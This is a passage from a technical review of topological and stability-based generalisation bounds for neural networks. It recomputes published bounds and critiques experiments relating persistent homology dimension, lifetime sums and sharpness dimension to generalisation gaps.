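$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_S(\mathcal{W}_{S,U})\big]\le2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac Bn+\delta L+\beta^{1/3}\Big(1+B\sqrt{4D\log(1/\delta)}\Big)\right].$$

The proof requires $D>0$, although the theorem does not state this condition. A finite set has $D=0$, and letting $\delta$ shrink to zero then leaves a bound of $2B/n+2\beta^{1/3}$, with no complexity term. This bound fails for a million fixed classifiers that err independently on half of all data, with 10,000 training examples. Because the set is fixed, it satisfies the stability assumption for every $\beta>0$. Choosing $\beta=n^{-3/2}$ gives a bound of 2.0 percentage points, but the average worst-case gap is about 2.4, so the theorem cannot cover finite training runs.

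### How stable is SGD?

Tuci and colleagues derive random set stability from the stability of the individual iterates. If replacing one example moves the $k$-th iterate by at most $\delta_k$ on average, then

$$\beta\le L\sum_{k=1}^T\delta_k.$$

In the convex case, $\delta_k$ is at most $2L\eta k/n$, so the sum is of order $T^2/n$. For 50,000 examples, 5,000 steps of size 0.01 and $L=1$, the sum gives $\beta\le5.0$, which is vacuous for losses between 0 and 1. The final bound is below 100 percentage points only for runs shorter than about 190 steps.

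The sum is unnecessary here. Hardt and colleagues' bound on the distance between the two runs never decreases from one step to the next, so its final value also bounds the largest distance over the whole run. Replacing the sum with its last term gives $\beta\le2L^2\eta T/n$, or 0.002.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a gradient step can increase the distance between two runs. If the gradient is $M$-Lipschitz, one step of size $\eta$ multiplies that distance by at most $1+\eta M$. Hardt and colleagues use the fact that the runs are identical until they first draw the example that differs, which rarely happens early. If the steps have shrunk by then, the distance can grow only a little.

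Tuci and colleagues adapt this argument to SGD that projects the weights back onto a ball of radius $R$ after each step. The step sizes must fall at least as fast as $c/k$, with $c<1/M$. With $q=Mc/(Mc+1)$, their result is

$$\beta=\frac{4LR}{n-1}\left(\frac{L}{MR}\right)^{1/(Mc+1)}\sum_{k=1}^Tk^q.$$

The table takes $L=M=R=1$ and $c=1/2$, again with 50,000 examples and 5,000 steps. The last column uses the formula $3(\beta\log T)^{1/3}$.

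| Setting | $\beta$ from the sum | $\beta$ from the largest distance | Bound with the smaller $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex loss, steps of 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.0020 | 77 points |
| Non-convex loss, projected SGD, steps of $1/(2k)$ | 5.1 | 0.0014 | 68 points |

Tuci and colleagues say that the stability of projected SGD is of order $1/n$, but this holds only if the number of steps $T$ stays fixed as the training set size $n$ grows. For a fixed number of passes through the data, $T$ grows in proportion to $n$. The published $\beta$ then increases with $n$, as $n^{1/3}$ in this example, whereas the version based on the largest distance falls as $n^{-2/3}$.

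The step sizes are also unusual. They fall to 0.0001 by step 5,000, and their sum by then is only 4.5, compared with 50 for a constant step size of 0.01. The paper's experiments use Adam, which neither result covers.

### Memorised examples

A network that fits its training data perfectly cannot be very stable unless it also makes few errors on new data. Suppose that, under the 0–1 loss, every network in every trajectory classifies all its training examples correctly. If we replace one training example and retrain, the removed example is new to the second trajectory, while every network in the first classifies it correctly. If every network in the second trajectory misclassifies it, the losses differ by 1 however the networks are paired. So $\beta$ is at least the share of new examples that every network in a trajectory misclassifies.

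For 5,000 iterates, the formula $3(\beta\log T)^{1/3}$ is below 100 points only if this share is less than about 0.4%. A share of 5% gives 226 points. The version with $J=1$ can still be informative in such a case, provided the iterates rarely disagree on new examples.

The definition is even stricter because it takes the worst case over all training sets and data points. If a network memorises one mislabelled image when it is in the training set, but classifies it by its true content when it is not, $\beta$ rises to 1. The proof of the lemma needs only an average over samples, so a weaker assumption would be enough. The experiments estimate $\beta$ at between about 0.00006 and 0.0006, but they do not specifically test the removed examples, where memorisation has its largest effect.

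Katende (2026) argues in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* that good generalisation does not require stability either. The paper tracks how a change in one example spreads from step to step and gives a proof sketch for linear regression with more features than examples. In this setting, the fitted model can have low risk even though replacing one example changes some of its predictions considerably.

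### Chaotic training

Large learning rates create another difficulty. Tuci and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on random attractors, describe training at the edge of stability as chaotic, with nearby runs separating exponentially. If replacing one example first moves the weights by $10^{-7}$, and the distance between the two runs then grows by 1% per step, the runs are about 1 apart after some 1,600 steps. Comparing the iterates one by one then gives a value of $\beta$ too large to be useful.

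Yet two sets can stay close even when the paths through them diverge. One example is the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Two runs that start $10^{-6}$ apart are unrelated after about 20 steps. But over 5,000 steps, each run typically leaves no gap much wider than 0.002 in the interval, so every point of one run is close to some point of the other.

This works because the interval has one dimension. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, 5,000 evenly spread points are about 0.4 from their neighbours, and two such runs need not come close to each other. For a chaotic training run, random set stability is therefore plausible only if the attractor has a low dimension or the loss varies little across it.

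The requirement that the difference be at most $\beta J$ also fits chaotic training poorly. Replacing one example can separate the runs as much as replacing a thousand, so the typical mismatch $\gamma$ between partners may hardly depend on $J$. The definition must hold at $J=1$, so $\beta\ge\gamma$. However, the proof of the lemma uses only one value of $J$, and at that value $\gamma$ can replace $J\beta$. If replacing the whole training set still gave a mismatch of $\gamma$, $J=n$ would be the best choice, and the bound would be $2\gamma$ plus twice the Rademacher complexity on $n$ fresh points.

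The attractor paper has a theorem of this kind without mutual information. It replaces the trajectory in the fractal bound above with the attractor, and $D$ with the sharpness dimension. With $\beta=\delta=1/n$, $L=B=1$ and 50,000 examples, the bound is below 100 points only if the sharpness dimension is less than about 7. In the version with mutual information, the dimension term alone stays below 100 points up to a dimension of about 290.

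The theorem assumes, without proving, that the attractor is random-set-stable. Attractors can change abruptly when one training example is replaced. For gradient descent with small steps on a loss with one parameter and two local minima, the attractor includes both minima and every point between them. If replacing one example removes the shallower minimum, the attractor shrinks to the remaining minimum, and the vectors near the lost minimum are not close to any point in the new attractor.

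### Averages and Euclidean distances

The bounds based on random set stability control the worst-case gap only on average over training sets and seeds, whereas the bound of Foster and colleagues and the mutual information bounds hold with high probability.

For finite runs, stability gives another high-probability bound if every iterate is stable for each fixed batch order. Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák proved such a bound for single outputs in 2019. In the form that Foster and colleagues give, a union bound over $T$ iterates yields, with probability at least $1-\zeta$ and for losses between 0 and 1,

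$$G_S(\mathcal{W}_S)\le144\,\beta\log n\,\log\frac{5n^3T}{\zeta}+2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4T/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

For $\beta=1/n$ this bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithms, faster than the lemma's $n^{-1/3}$. But its constants are so large that for 50,000 examples and 5,000 iterates it gives 145 points, while the lemma gives 17. It becomes smaller than the lemma's bound at about 3.5 million examples.

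The topological versions also require Euclidean distance between weight vectors. The data-dependent pseudometric measures differences in loss on the training set, but the lemma evaluates the Rademacher complexity on fresh points. Two networks that fit every training example are at distance zero under the 0–1 loss, yet may disagree on many new examples.

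## Whether the topological measures track the generalisation gap

Most experiments in this field test the topological terms on their own, by checking whether training runs with larger terms also have larger generalisation gaps.

### Kendall's coefficient and its granulated form

Kendall's coefficient compares two rankings pair by pair. For every pair of training runs, one checks whether the run with the larger measure also has the larger gap. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, the coefficient is

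$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose four runs have gaps of 2, 4, 6 and 9 points and lifetime sums of 10, 30, 20 and 40. Five of the six pairs of runs are in the same order in both rankings and one is not, so $\tau=(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

A typical experiment combines six learning rates with six batch sizes, which gives 36 runs and 630 pairs. If the gap depends mainly on the learning rate, any measure that rises and falls with the learning rate gets a high $\tau$, even if it responds to batch size in the wrong direction. Yiding Jiang and colleagues introduced the granulated coefficient in 2020 to detect this. For each batch size, they compute $\tau$ over the runs that differ only in learning rate, then average the results to get $\psi_{LR}$. Swapping the roles of learning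 rate and batch size gives $\psi_{BS}$, and the mean of the two is the average granulated coefficient $\Psi$.

Even with granulation, the settings still affect $\Psi$, because one of them varies within each group. If the gap always rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size, the ratio of learning rate to batch size gets a perfect $\Psi$ of 1. This ratio is known before training starts, so a high $\Psi$ alone does not show that a measure captures anything about the trajectory.

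### First results for the persistent homology dimension

Birdal and colleagues estimated the persistent homology dimension for AlexNet and three smaller networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For AlexNet trained with SGD on CIFAR-100, they varied only the learning rate at each batch size. Kendall's coefficient between the dimension and the generalisation gap was 0.93 at batch size 64, 0.36 at 100 and 0.73 at 128, with an average p-value of 0.016 over the batch sizes.

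They also tried to change the dimension directly by adding its estimate, which is differentiable, to the training loss of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Over ten trials, the penalty improved test accuracy, especially at learning rates where the network otherwise trained poorly. This experiment tests an intervention rather than just a correlation, but the penalty also changes how the optimiser moves, and it may have helped mainly by making runs converge that otherwise would not have.

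### Lifetime sums and magnitude on larger networks

Andreeva and colleagues tested three vision transformers (ViT, Swin and CaiT) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two graph networks (GraphSage and GatedGCN) on MNIST digits converted to graphs. Each run started from weights with 100% training accuracy and continued for 5,000 iterations, usually with Adam. The 6×6 grid covered batch sizes from 8 to 256 and learning rates across a 100-fold range. They estimated the generalisation gap as the final training accuracy minus the lowest of the test accuracies measured every 100 iterations.

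The table gives the granulated coefficients when the distance is the data-dependent pseudometric computed from the training loss.

| Network and data | Lifetime sum: $\psi_{LR}$ | $\psi_{BS}$ | $\Psi$ | Persistent homology dimension: $\psi_{LR}$ | $\psi_{BS}$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.13 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 | −0.71 | 0.03 |
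| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.97 | −0.57 | 0.19 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.91 | −0.19 | 0.36 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.27 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The lifetime sum has a higher average than the dimension in every row. For ViT on CIFAR-10, the dimension's plain Kendall coefficient is still 0.61, so its failure on batch size would be easy to miss without granulation. Positive magnitude at scale $\sqrt n$ does about as well as the lifetime sum on the transformers, with averages between 0.40 and 0.79. On the graph networks it scores 0.53 and 0.85.

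In the transformer rows, the two measures have almost the same $\psi_{LR}$, and in five of the six rows their $\psi_{BS}$ values are equal or nearly equal in size but opposite in sign. We would expect this if both measures simply ranked the runs by their settings. All measures that always fall as the batch size grows get the same $\psi_{BS}$, and all measures that always rise get that value with the opposite sign. If this reading is right, the 0.47 for Swin on CIFAR-100 measures how well batch size itself orders the gaps, and the lifetime sum beats the dimension only because it changes with batch size in the right direction.

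Measures with equal coefficients can still produce different rankings, and some results don't fit this pattern. For CaiT on CIFAR-100, positive magnitude at scale 0.01 has $\psi_{LR}=0.76$ and $\psi_{BS}=0.53$, compared with 0.67 and 0.13 for several other measures. This is better evidence that a measure can reflect more than the settings, but the theorem does not explain results at such a small scale.

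Euclidean distance gives less consistent results. For ViT on CIFAR-10, the lifetime sum has $\psi_{BS}=-0.31$ and an average of 0.32. Andreeva and colleagues suggest that the random projections used to compress the transformers' weights may partly explain this. For the graph networks, which needed no projections, the Euclidean lifetime sum has averages of 0.74 and 0.84, slightly above those in the table. The results for Swin on CIFAR-100 are unclear because the main text gives an average of 0.74 for the Euclidean lifetime sum and the appendix gives 0.46. Positive magnitude at scale 0.01 is nearly constant on the graph networks and has averages between 0.06 and 0.35, depending on the network and the distance.

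Andreeva and colleagues repeated the ViT experiment on CIFAR-10 with SGD and RMSprop, and the lifetime sum and magnitude did about as well as they had with Adam. The persistent homology dimension also did well with SGD, so its poor results in the table may be due as much to Adam as to the size of the networks.

### Confounding by learning rate and batch size

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, tested whether the settings explain the correlations for the persistent homology dimension. They repeated a 6×6 grid from the 2023 paper that introduced the data-dependent pseudometric. Unlike Andreeva and colleagues, they trained from random weights with plain SGD until convergence and then recorded 5,000 more iterations. The tasks were predicting Californian house prices and classifying MNIST and CIFAR-10 images,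 with ten random seeds for each of the first two and one for CIFAR-10.

For comparison, they included the length of the final weight vector and the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which are both much simpler. The table gives the average granulated coefficients.

| Network and data | Dimension, Euclidean | Dimension, loss-based | Length of final weights | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
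| 5 layers, housing | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.73 | 0.79 | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.83 | −0.91 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.07 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

On the three classification tasks, the ratio orders the gaps at least as well as either dimension, if its sign is ignored. It works less well on the housing data, where the length of the weights does best. The length is inconsistent, though, since longer weights go with larger gaps there but with smaller gaps in classification. The loss-based dimension fails for AlexNet because several runs with high learning rates have a very high dimension but a small gap. These runs had reached 100% training accuracy like the others, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why they differed from those in the 2023 paper.

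Next, they controlled for the learning rate using partial correlations. At each batch size, they regressed the dimension and the gap on the learning rate, then computed the rank correlation between the residuals. For the Euclidean dimension, the correlation remained significant in only about a third of the 24 combinations of network, dataset and batch size. For the five-layer network on MNIST, it remained significant only at batch size 32.

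The loss-based dimension's partial correlation with the generalisation gap, controlling for learning rate, varied in sign. For the seven-layer network on MNIST, it was positive and significant at all six batch sizes, ranging from 0.30 to 0.82. On the housing data, it was significantly negative in seven of the twelve cases. At batch size 200, for example, it was −0.82 for the seven-layer network, whose average granulated coefficient is 0.51. In those seven cases, a higher dimension goes with a smaller gap, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Tan and colleagues consider the loss-based dimension possibly the better measure because the learning rate explains away fewer of its correlations, but these negative correlations count against it.

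In their last test on the grid, they checked whether the dimension and the gap are independent once the learning rate and batch size are fixed. They estimated the mutual information between the two and compared it with its values after shuffling runs with identical settings. The dependence was not significant in 20 of the 24 tests on MNIST, but it was significant in 20 of the 24 on the housing data. Mutual information does not show the direction of a relationship.

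A non-significant result is weak evidence of independence here. Runs with identical settings differ only in their seed, so their dimensions are close together, and the estimates are noisy. When Tan and colleagues re-estimated the loss-based dimension of AlexNet runs from a later stretch of 5,000 iterations, the Kendall coefficient between the new and earlier rankings was 0.11 to 0.46. A ranking this unstable is unlikely to correlate strongly with the generalisation gap, even if the underlying dimension does.

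### Poor initial weights and wider networks

Tan and colleagues also used adversarial initialisation to produce networks that generalise badly, instead of varying the learning rate and batch size. In this method, a network first learns random labels for the training inputs, then trains on the true labels from those weights. Its generalisation gap ends up larger than that of a network that starts from random weights. On AlexNet, both versions of the dimension were correctly higher for the adversarially initialised networks. On a smaller convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and the five-layer network trained on MNIST, both were lower with adversarial initialisation.

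The dimension alone can therefore rank networks in the wrong order. This does not contradict the theorems, because the initial weights now depend on the training inputs, which may increase the dependence term and account for the larger gap.

In the other experiment, Tan and colleagues varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. As the network grew wider, its test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern known as double descent, while the generalisation gap changed steadily in one direction. The Euclidean dimension followed the double descent and the loss-based dimension was unstable, so neither tracked the gap. The researchers suggest that the Euclidean dimension may reflect how well networks of different widths converge.

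The evaluation of the newer measures addresses some of these criticisms. Andreeva and colleagues report $\psi_{LR}$ and $\psi_{BS}$ separately, and both usually have the right sign for the lifetime sum. However, they do not report partial correlations or conditional independence tests, and they do not vary the width or the initialisation. Tan and colleagues tested only the dimension, so it is unknown how the lifetime sum and positive magnitude would perform in their experiments.

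### Diffusion models and different sample sizes

Later papers tested new kinds of model. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, from June 2025, trains image generators with Adam at different learning rates and batch sizes. It measures the gap in the denoising loss, which penalises errors in predicting the noise added to an image. On two small datasets, one of butterflies and one of flowers, the gap clearly tends to rise with both the lifetime sum and positive magnitude. On MNIST the trend holds for positive magnitude but is less clear for the lifetime sum, possibly because some runs had not converged.

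Tuci and colleagues' 2025 paper on stability also varied the number of training examples. They fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-100 and GraphSage on MNIST with four learning rates, four batch sizes and five sample sizes. At each sample size they fitted a straight line to the lifetime sum as a function of the gap. The line steepened as the sample grew, which they regard as strong support for their theorem.

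A simpler explanation for the steeper lines is that more data usually shrinks the gap. If every gap halves while the lifetime sums stay the same, the slope doubles regardless of the theorem. The theorem also contains the square root of the logarithm of the lifetime sum, whereas the plots use the sum itself. The correlation between the lifetime sum and the gap weakened with more data, especially for GraphSage. Tuci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reaching a local minimum on larger training sets.

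### Training at the edge of stability

The older measures had mixed results when Tuci and colleagues compared them with their sharpness dimension in the 2026 paper on random attractors. In one experiment, they trained a three-layer network with 12,960 weights on MNIST, using SGD at 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The persistent homology dimension failed to track the gap, the lifetime sum had a weak positive correlation with it, and the sharpness dimension tracked it best. For a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, most of the measures had similar average granulated coefficients. The persistent homology dimension of the last 5,000 training iterates had the highest average by a small margin, while the sharpness dimension had the highest plain Kendall coefficient.

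They also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and learns to generalise much later. A two-layer network learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, over 20,000 passes through the data. They computed the measures at 100 checkpoints in each run. The lifetime sum correlated consistently with the gap, and the sharpness dimension did as well or better in most configurations. But these correlations are over time within a run. The gap falls as the network begins to generalise, so any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with it, including the number of steps so far.

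The largest test used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained from scratch on the WikiText-2 collection of Wikipedia articles. With the AdamW optimiser, the largest curvature of the loss had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, although theories based on flat minima predict a positive one. Smoothed versions of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across three optimisers. The persistent homology dimension and the lifetime sum were useful in only some settings.

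The formula for the sharpness dimension includes the learning rate, so across a grid of different learning rates, some of its correlation with the generalisation gap may come from the learning rate alone.

### Path length

The lifetime sum at $\alpha=1$ has a similar connection to the learning rate. Joining each iterate to the next gives one way to connect all the iterates, and the minimum spanning tree is the shortest way. Its length is therefore at most the distance the run has travelled:

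$$E_1(\mathcal{W})\le\sum_k\|w_{k+1}-w_k\|.$$

For SGD, the right-hand side is the sum over all steps of the learning rate times the length of the gradient. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step, so each step has length at most about $\eta\sqrt d$. For the ViT with 2.7 million weights, 5,000 steps can therefore cover a distance of at most about 82 at $\eta=10^{-5}$ and 8,200 at $\eta=10^{-3}$. Because these limits differ by a factor of 100, the lifetime sum may largely measure step size.

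The tree can be exactly as long as the path. Suppose all steps have the same length $r$ and are at right angles to one another, as steps of random noise nearly are in millions of dimensions. The distance between two iterates $m$ steps apart is then $r\sqrt m$, which is smallest for consecutive iterates. Kruskal's algorithm therefore picks exactly the edges between consecutive iterates, and the lifetime sum equals the path length.

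The shape of the trajectory matters when the run returns close to earlier iterates. If 5,000 iterates jump back and forth between two tight clusters 1 apart, the path is about 5,000 long, but the tree can be little longer than 1. Dividing the lifetime sum by the path length would separate shape from step size, but none of these papers reports this ratio.

With a loss-based distance, the same argument bounds the lifetime sum by the total change in the losses from step to step. For the 0–1 loss, this total is the share of training examples whose predictions switch between right and wrong at each step, added up over the run. The link to the learning rate is less direct, though larger steps usually cause more switches.

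Comparisons with gradient-based measures are the nearest thing to a control. For ViT on CIFAR-10, Andreeva and colleagues found that the variance of the gradients tracks the gap about as well as the lifetime sum and positive magnitude. They write that they aim to show that topology matters, not to outperform such measures. The diffusion paper finds that the lifetime sum behaves very much like a measure based on squared gradient length. We would expect both results if the lifetime sum mostly measures how far the optimiser moves. A stricter test would compare runs with equal path lengths, or repeat each setting with many seeds and compare only runs within the same setting.

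### What a correlation says about the bound

Nobody has measured the dependence term in these experiments, so even a correlation that remained after these controls would support only part of a bound. An upper bound also does not imply that the gap rises whenever the complexity term does.

The complexity term also changes too little to account for the differences in the gap, a mismatch that rank correlations do not detect. In the 2025 fine-tuning experiments by Tuci and colleagues, a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised the ViT's worst-case gap from 6.4 to 12.8 points at batch size 128. With 50,000 examples, 5,000 iterates and an average edge of 0.1, multiplying the lifetime sum by ten raises the complexity terms of Theorem 3.4 by only about 0.4 points.

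The dependence term might explain the correlation instead. For Langevin dynamics, the bound on the KL divergence sums the squared gradient norms, each multiplied by the step size. Larger gradients therefore increase both the path length and the bound on the dependence term. If the gap grows because the trajectory contains more information about the training data, the lifetime sum could rise with it even if the trajectory's shape had no effect on the gap. Tan and colleagues suspect that mutual information dominates in some of their experiments, which would explain why the dimension fails there.

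Most of the favourable evidence also comes from one group of researchers. Umut Şimşekli co-authored the papers by Birdal and colleagues and by Andreeva and colleagues, the diffusion paper, and both papers by Tuci and colleagues. Tolga Birdal co-authored all of these except the diffusion paper. The critique by Tan and colleagues comes from a separate team, but it covers only the persistent homology dimension.

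Their grid would suit an independent test of the lifetime sum. It has ten seeds per setting on two of its datasets, and on MNIST a higher learning rate goes with a smaller gap, the reverse of the fine-tuning experiments. A measure that only rose with the learning rate would therefore correlate negatively with the gap on MNIST.

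## How large the bounds are for neural networks

Judging whether a bound is small enough to be useful requires estimating every term in it, because a correlation doesn't show how large the bound is. Tuci and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper on stability and believe they were the first to do so for the worst-case gap over a trajectory. They estimated bounds of 48 to 105 percentage points and measured gaps of 4.6 to 12.8 points.

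### The evaluated bound

Tuci and colleagues experimented with a ViT with about 1.2 million weights on CIFAR-100 and GraphSage with about 200,000 weights on MNIST. They trained each network to convergence, then fine-tuned it for 500 steps on data it had not seen and recorded the worst-case gap over those steps.

The result therefore applies to a short fine-tuning run from a fixed starting point rather than to training from scratch. With Adam and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 500 steps can move each weight by about 0.005. The starting network does not depend on the fine-tuning data, so Hoeffding's inequality alone would bound its generalisation gap by 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples.

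To get a number, they combine their lemma for blocks of $J$ examples with Massart's lemma for $T$ iterates:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{J}}+2J\beta.$$

The trajectory enters this formula only through the number of iterates and the stability parameter $\beta$, with no lifetime sum, magnitude or dimension.

### Recomputing the results

For the ViT with learning rate $10^{-5}$ and batch size 64, the estimated $\beta$ is 0.000216 and the published bound is 68.5 points. With $T=500$, however, the formula's minimum is 53 points, at a block size of about 405.

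The difference comes from the appendix's formula for the best block size $J$, which has $\log T$ in the denominator instead of the numerator and gives $J\approx120$. Since $J$ must divide the number of training examples, Tuci and colleagues round it to the nearest divisor, 125, which gives 68.5 points. Block sizes of 50, 100, 125 and 250 reproduce all eight published values to within 0.01 points.

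The table compares the published bounds with the true minimum of the formula. The values in the last column also use centred loss vectors in Massart's lemma, which halves the first term. If the number of examples is a multiple of 1,000, rounding $J$ to one of its divisors would add less than two points to the recomputed values.

| Network | Learning rate | Batch size | $10^4\beta$ | Measured gap | Published bound | Best $J$ | Best $J$, centred losses |
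|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | $10^{-4}$ | 64 | 4.72 | 10.2 | 104.4 | 68 | 43 |
| ViT | $10^{-4}$ | 128 | 5.52 | 12.8 | 105.2 | 72 | 45 |
| ViT | $10^{-5}$ | 64 | 2.16 | 7.2 | 68.5 | 53 | 33 |
| ViT | $10^{-5}$ | 128 | 2.24 | 6.4 | 68.7 | 53 | 33 |
| GraphSage | $10^{-4}$ | 64 | 2.56 | 5.5 | 75.6 | 56 | 35 |
| GraphSage | $10^{-4}$ | 128 | 2.64 | 5.2 | 75.8 | 56 | 35 |
| GraphSage | $10^{-5}$ | 64 | 0.64 | 4.6 | 47.8 | 35 | 22 |
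| GraphSage | $10^{-5}$ | 128 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 48.6 | 38 | 24 |

The published bounds are 8 to 15 times the measured gaps. With both corrections, they are about 3.5 to 7 times the gaps, and all eight are well below 100 points. The error in the appendix therefore made the results look worse than they are.

The learning rates and the size of the fine-tuning set are unclear. The main text gives learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, but the table of results lists $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. The fine-tuning set was probably not the full 50,000 images of CIFAR-100. In the first row, the appendix's formula gives $J\approx71$, and Tuci and colleagues used 50. If the set had contained 50,000 images, their rounding rule would have selected 80, which divides 50,000 and is closer to 71.

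Tuci and colleagues argue that the bound adapts to how well a model generalises, because smaller generalisation gaps come with smaller values of $\beta$. This holds for the learning rate, since lowering it reduces both the bound and the gap for each network. It doesn't hold for batch size, because going from 64 to 128 raises the bound in all four comparisons, while the gap rises in only two and falls in the other two.

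### How reliable is the stability estimate?

To estimate $\beta$, they replaced 50 training examples, retrained with the same seed and compared the two trajectories. They matched each network in the first trajectory to the network in the second with the smallest average difference in loss over a sample of data points. The estimate is the largest of these differences divided by 50. They repeated this for five seeds, on 500 training examples and on 500 unseen ones, and kept the larger of the two results.

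Under the 0–1 loss, we can convert the estimates into counts of data points. In the last row, $0.00008\times50\times500=2$ and the reported spread over seeds is zero, so the worst-matched network in every run differed from its closest partner on 2 of 500 data points. The other rows correspond to averages between 1.6 and 13.8 points.

The definition of random set stability is much stricter, because it limits the difference at every possible data point and averages only over seeds. Suppose the five seeds represented all of the algorithm's randomness, and at least one of them gave a network that differs from each of its partners at some data point. Then for some selection of networks the average difference at some point would be at least $1/5$, and $\beta$ would be at least $0.2/50=0.004$. For the last row, this is 50 times the reported value and would raise the bound from 24 to 88 points with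 centred losses, and from 38 to 139 without.

The proof of the lemma needs only averages over data points, but one of these averages is over the removed examples, which the experiment does not test separately. The estimate may therefore be too low even if only averages are required.

The lemma can be used to check the estimate of $\beta$. With blocks of one example, it bounds the average worst-case gap by $2\beta$ plus the share of new examples that some iterates classify correctly and others misclassify. For the ViT with a gap of 7.2 points and $\beta=0.000216$, this share must be at least 7.1% across the 500 networks; otherwise, the estimate of $\beta$ is too small. The paper does not report the share, though it would be easy to measure.

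### Adding the shape of the trajectory

The topological versions of the bound would not have improved these numbers. Take the same ViT run, for which $\beta^{1/3}=0.06$. The theorem for the lifetime sum then gives

$$0.06\left(4+2\sqrt{2\log(1+K_{n,\alpha}E_\alpha)}\right).$$

The constant $L$ in $K_{n,\alpha}$ must bound the difference in loss between two networks, relative to the distance between them, at every possible data point. If two networks classify even one possible input differently, their 0–1 losses differ by 1 there, so $L$ is at least one over the distance between them. Each edge of the minimum spanning tree that joins two such networks therefore adds at least 2 to $K_{n,\alpha}E_\alpha$, however short the edge is. If all 499 edges join such networks, the quantity inside the logarithm is at least 999 and the bound is at least 69 points.

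Positive magnitude gives a better bound of 54 points. With this value of $L$, all 500 networks count as separate at the best scale, and simply counting iterates gives the same bound at the block size used in that theorem, $J=\beta^{-2/3}\approx278$.

A smoother, bounded loss could have a smaller Lipschitz constant, but someone would have to estimate it.

### Inserting the persistent homology dimension

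The bound of Birdal and colleagues looks much tighter if we leave out its constant $M$, which measures dependence on the data. With $M=L=B=1$, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 14 percentage points for a dimension of 1, 32 for 10 and 97 for 100. It becomes vacuous at a dimension of about 106.

The fitted dimension can be low for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Suppose the recorded iterates form a random walk in a very high-dimensional space, with steps of length $r$ at right angles to one another. In a random subset of $p$ out of $T$ iterates, neighbours are separated by about $T/p$ steps, and so by a distance of about $r\sqrt{T/p}$. The tree's total length is therefore about $r\sqrt{Tp}$. Plotted against $p$ on logarithmic scales, this length has a slope of $1/2$, so the estimated dimension is $1/(1-\tfrac12)=2$, whatever the network or the labels. A run that moves in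 a straight line has a slope of 0 and an estimated dimension of 1.

A network fitting random labels can produce such a path too. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had a gap of 90 points on random labels, but with $M=1$, a dimension of 2 gives a bound of only 17 points. The theorem would hold in that case only if $M$ were at least about $e^{9{,}700}$, so a small value computed with $M=1$ does not guarantee a small gap.

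### Inserting the sharpness dimension

The sharpness dimension, by contrast, is too large even without the dependence term. In their 2026 paper on random attractors, Tuci and colleagues compute the stretching rates from the Hessian of the loss on random batches. We can calculate a lower limit on the resulting dimension from the architecture alone.

Their smallest MNIST network has 12,960 weights, of which $784\times16=12{,}544$ connect the 784 pixels to the 16 units in the first layer. A batch of $b$ images spans at most $b$ directions in pixel space. Changing a first-layer unit's incoming weights at right angles to all these images doesn't change the network's outputs on the batch. When $b<784$, the Hessian therefore has zero curvature in at least $16(784-b)$ directions. A gradient step neither stretches nor shrinks distances along these directions, so their rates are exactly zero.

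The definition adds up the rates in decreasing order until the sum becomes negative, and a rate of zero cannot make it negative. The sharpness dimension is therefore at least $16(784-b)$. For batches of 128 images this is 10,496. With 60,000 training images, $B=1$ and $\delta=1/n$, the dimension term is then at least

$$4\sqrt{\frac{10{,}496\,\log60{,}000}{60{,}000}}\approx5.5,$$

or 550 percentage points. It can fall below 100 points only if the dimension is less than about 340, which requires batches of at least 763 images. For the larger MNIST network, whose first layer has 200 units, the dimension is at least 131,200 with batches of 128.

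These figures, like the experiments, use the rates at one trained parameter vector. The theorem uses the largest rates over the whole attractor, so if the trained vector lies on the attractor, the dimension in the theorem is at least as large as the one computed from that vector.

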